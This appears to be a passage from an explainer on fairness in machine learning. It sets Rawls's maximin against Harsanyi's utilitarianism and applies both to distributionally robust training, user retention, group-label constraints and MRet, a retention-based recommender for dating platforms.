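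Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, attacked the *maximin* rule, which judges every option by its worst outcome. Suppose someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Under maximin, they must turn down the Chicago job because the plane could crash, however unlikely that is. Harsanyi also describes a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug because they are worse off, although the other patient would benefit far more. Protecting the worst-off group in training has the same fault when it helps that group slightly and harms the others much more.

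Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguished maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty from maximin as a standard of fair distribution, and argued for the standard without relying on the rule. That answers the flight example but not the antibiotic one. He replied to the antibiotic example that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the institutions of a society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi thought this a poor defence, since a country dividing up its medical resources faces the same choice. Even if Rawls's reply holds, a single speech recogniser is hardly one of society's basic institutions, so his theory supports a developer's use of robust training by analogy at most.

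Harsanyi proposed that people should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. A rational person would then pick the option with the highest average utility. If utility falls in proportion to loss, that option is the model trained on average loss. But harm may grow faster than loss, since a few wrong words may be a nuisance while many make a transcript useless. If harm grows with the square of the loss, average harm is 0.058 for the original model, 0.038 with protection that raises average loss slightly, and 0.169 with protection that raises it a lot. Someone following Harsanyi's principle would then accept the first kind of protection and reject the second, which seems right.

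Harsanyi's charge of extreme caution also applies only partly to robust training. He pointed out that someone who follows maximin behaves as if the worst outcome were nearly certain. Similarly, CVaR at 20% treats a user as certain to be in the worst-served fifth, with an equal chance of being anyone in it. CVaR at 100% is the average loss, and it approaches maximin as the fraction approaches zero, so the objection gets stronger as the developer tries to protect smaller groups.

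Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals rather than the technicalities of decision theory. Rawls's model represents autonomy and reciprocity, and Harsanyi's represents impersonality. No experiment on users could settle that disagreement. Rawls described a position between the two, *restricted utility*, which guarantees everyone a decent minimum and then maximises the average. He conceded that this was much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism, though he expected endless disputes over where to set the minimum.

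For a service that retrains on its users, an obvious minimum standard is the highest loss at which a group still keeps its share of users. If that loss were 0.35, the developer would choose the protection that raises average loss less. If only the other kind were available, reweighting could not meet the limit, and the developer would need a better model or more data.

### A utilitarian who counts later rounds

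Average-loss training does not account for how today's model affects tomorrow's data. In the example with the small increase, protection adds 0.004 to the average loss in every round. Suppose that without it some minority users leave, and the next version has a loss of 0.54 for the minority and still 0.10 for the majority. The average on the original mix of users is then 0.188, and the two policies have the same total loss over two rounds. If the minority's loss stays at 0.54 for a third round, protection has the lower total, even without giving the worst-off any special weight. Where protection raises the average loss to 0.41, it could never come out ahead this way, because the unprotected average would be only 0.28 even if the minority's loss rose to 1.

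This argument requires the utilitarian to count people who have left. In the earlier mean-estimation example, thirty rounds of average-loss training reduced current users' average loss from 1.00 to 0.63 and left the service with about 5,500 users, compared with about 3,160 if it had remained fair. The unfair service looks better if only current users count. But the average loss for new arrivals, who come equally from both groups, rose from 1.00 to 1.36. How much that matters depends on what happens to those who leave, because someone who finds a better recogniser loses much less than someone who has to go back to typing.

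### Whether the worst-off are a group at all

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method is open to another criticism made of Rawls, that he protects an abstract worst-off group instead of actual demographic groups or individuals. Rawls had a recognisable class in mind, the people with the lowest incomes, whereas DRO protects whoever has the highest loss under the current model, and these may be different people after the next update. Wang and colleagues warn that in classification this high-loss group may consist mainly of scattered misclassified examples, so that reducing its loss doesn't help a disadvantaged community. When the bound is loose, training can improve the model for these examples while making it worse for the minority.

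The arguments from reciprocity and stability are then much weaker, because people who each had one bad recording may be well served overall and have little reason to leave. Those arguments apply only if the same people keep getting bad service, which is another reason to average losses by user before training.

### Loans, criminal justice and admissions

The problem is more serious when a model makes decisions about people. Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using their method for loans, criminality or admissions, partly because the people it protects may not be the groups known to have suffered discrimination. They also regard fairness as fundamentally a causal question. A list of losses cannot show whether a bank would have approved the same applicant if she had been white.

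The loss may also fail to measure what people want from the model. Speech recognition users want accurate results, but a loan applicant wants the loan. Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In one group, all the errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, and in the other, they are all approvals of people who default. If every error counts equally, the two groups have the same risk, so a robust objective gives no reason to change the model.

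The recorded outcomes may be biased too. A model that predicts arrests accurately for every group will reproduce any bias in whom the police arrest. Several experiments described earlier used convenient public datasets on reoffending or law school admissions. Good worst-group accuracy on these datasets does not make a method fit for use in courts or admissions offices.

For these decisions, constraints based on group labels are usually more suitable because they can target a specific kind of error in a named group. They also need monitoring, since some of them still fail over repeated rounds, as the earlier analysis of retention showed. Wang and colleagues describe methods for working with few labels. FairDSR predicts the missing labels and applies the fairness constraint only to people whose predicted group is fairly certain. APOD chooses whom to label next from the most under-represented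 or misclassified subgroups.

A trusted third party can also hold the labels and either test the model, tell the developer which features are closely correlated with race, or prepare the data. Wang and colleagues note that this costs money, exposes the data to another organisation's security failures and leaves the developer unable to check the labels.

### More data, or more than one model

If a model serves a group of users badly because it has seen too few of them, collecting more data from them is a better remedy than robust training. A developer can test this by removing half of the group's examples and retraining. Suppose that going from 2,000 examples to 1,000 raises the group's loss from 0.50 to 0.60. If each doubling of the data keeps reducing the loss by the same factor, another 2,000 examples would bring it down to about 0.42. The developer can then compare the cost of recording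 those examples with how much worse robust training would make the model for the majority. If halving the data barely changes the loss, more recordings of the same kind will probably not help.

New recordings can also help large networks, for which reweighting is ineffective because they can fit every training example. But someone has to know whom to record. Robust training can help with this even if the developer never releases the resulting model. By listening to the recordings with the most weight, the developer may discover an accent or a type of microphone that nobody had considered.

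When groups need different answers, more data cannot remove the conflict, and separate or personalised models may be the only way to serve everyone well. In the mean-estimation example, the fairest shared model has a loss of 1 for both groups, whereas separate models would have a loss of 0. However, the system must then choose the right model for each person. Anyone given the wrong one has a loss of 4, so separate models have a lower average loss than the shared one only if fewer than a quarter of users get the wrong model. If these mistakes fall mostly on the smaller group, that group could end up worse off than with the shared model.

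Separate models also divide the training data, which can hurt a small group whose predictions were better when the model also learned from the larger group. A compromise is to train one model on everybody and adapt it slightly to each user, or to offer a setting that users can change themselves. Adapting the model to a user's own corrections helps only those who stay long enough to make some, so it may come too late for people driven away in the first week.

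### Optimising retention directly

A developer whose aim is to keep users could train for retention and leave fairness out of the objective. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) does this for services such as online dating, where two people match if each likes the other. Systems that maximise the total number of matches give most of them to people who are already popular, and users with few matches are more likely to leave.

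Their method, MRet, first learns a retention curve f for each user, which gives the probability of staying as a function of the number of matches so far. When user x arrives and the system has one recommendation to make, each candidate y gets the score

[f(x, mₓ + r) − f(x, mₓ)] + [f(y, m_y + r) − f(y, m_y)],

where mₓ and m_y are their current numbers of matches and r is the probability that they match. The score adds the gains in retention on both sides.

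For example, suppose that people stay with a probability of 50% if they have no matches, 80% if they have one and 95% if they have ten or more, rising linearly in between. A newcomer with no matches has a 60% chance of matching with a candidate who already has ten matches, and a 40% chance with one who has none. Recommending the popular candidate would raise the newcomer's probability of staying by 18 points and leave the candidate's unchanged. Recommending the other candidate would raise both people's by 12 points, for a total of 24, so MRet recommends that one.

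Finding the best list of several recommendations is NP-hard, which makes it intractable for large services. MRet instead sorts candidates by a score derived from a lower bound on the total gain. The bound assumes that each additional match raises retention by less than the one before. In a test small enough to search every possible list, MRet performed almost identically to the exhaustive search.

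Kishimoto and colleagues compared MRet with random recommendations, match maximisation and FairCo, which promotes people who have had little exposure relative to their expected chance of matching. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users on each side, MRet kept the most users but produced only about 70% as many matches as match maximisation. FairCo kept fewer users than MRet, even after tuning and in a version that aimed for equal exposure. FairCo gave out matches without regard to how many each person needed to stay. Under a version of MRet that was given the true retention curves, most of the users who stayed had at least as many matches as they needed.

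A second simulation used data on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from a Japanese dating platform. Matches were rare, and MRet again kept the most users, while FairCo and random recommendations both kept clearly fewer than match maximisation. The researchers estimated the retention curves from 60,000 records by checking whether people who logged in during February 2025 logged in again in March.

The results are good evidence that equal exposure does not reliably retain users, but the comparison favours MRet because the simulated users left according to retention curves that only MRet had learned. In reality, people who match often may be keener users who would have stayed anyway, in which case giving someone else an extra match would help less than the curve suggests. The tests also took match probabilities as given and did not retrain the model that predicts them, so they do not show what happens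 when departures change the training data.

Maximising retention doesn't necessarily protect a minority either. For a speech recogniser, it would mean weighting each user by how steeply their retention falls as loss rises. If retention is 1 − R, everyone has the same weight, which is the same as average-loss training. If it is exp(−R), a user with a loss of 0.5 gets only about two thirds of the weight of one with a loss of 0.1, so badly served users count for less. They count for more only if people tolerate small errors and leave over large ones. With retention of 1 − R², for example, departures in the table's example would fall from 5.8% under average-loss training to 3.8% under protection that adds little to the majority's loss.

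A retention objective gives no weight to people who cannot leave, however badly the system serves them. It is therefore reasonable when the badly served are also the most likely to leave, but a poor choice for someone who depends on dictation because of a disability and would keep using almost any recogniser. Kishimoto and colleagues also suggest that a platform might put more weight on one side, such as the men on a dating service, who are often the paying users. That may be sensible for the business, but it could move the service further from protecting whoever it serves worst.
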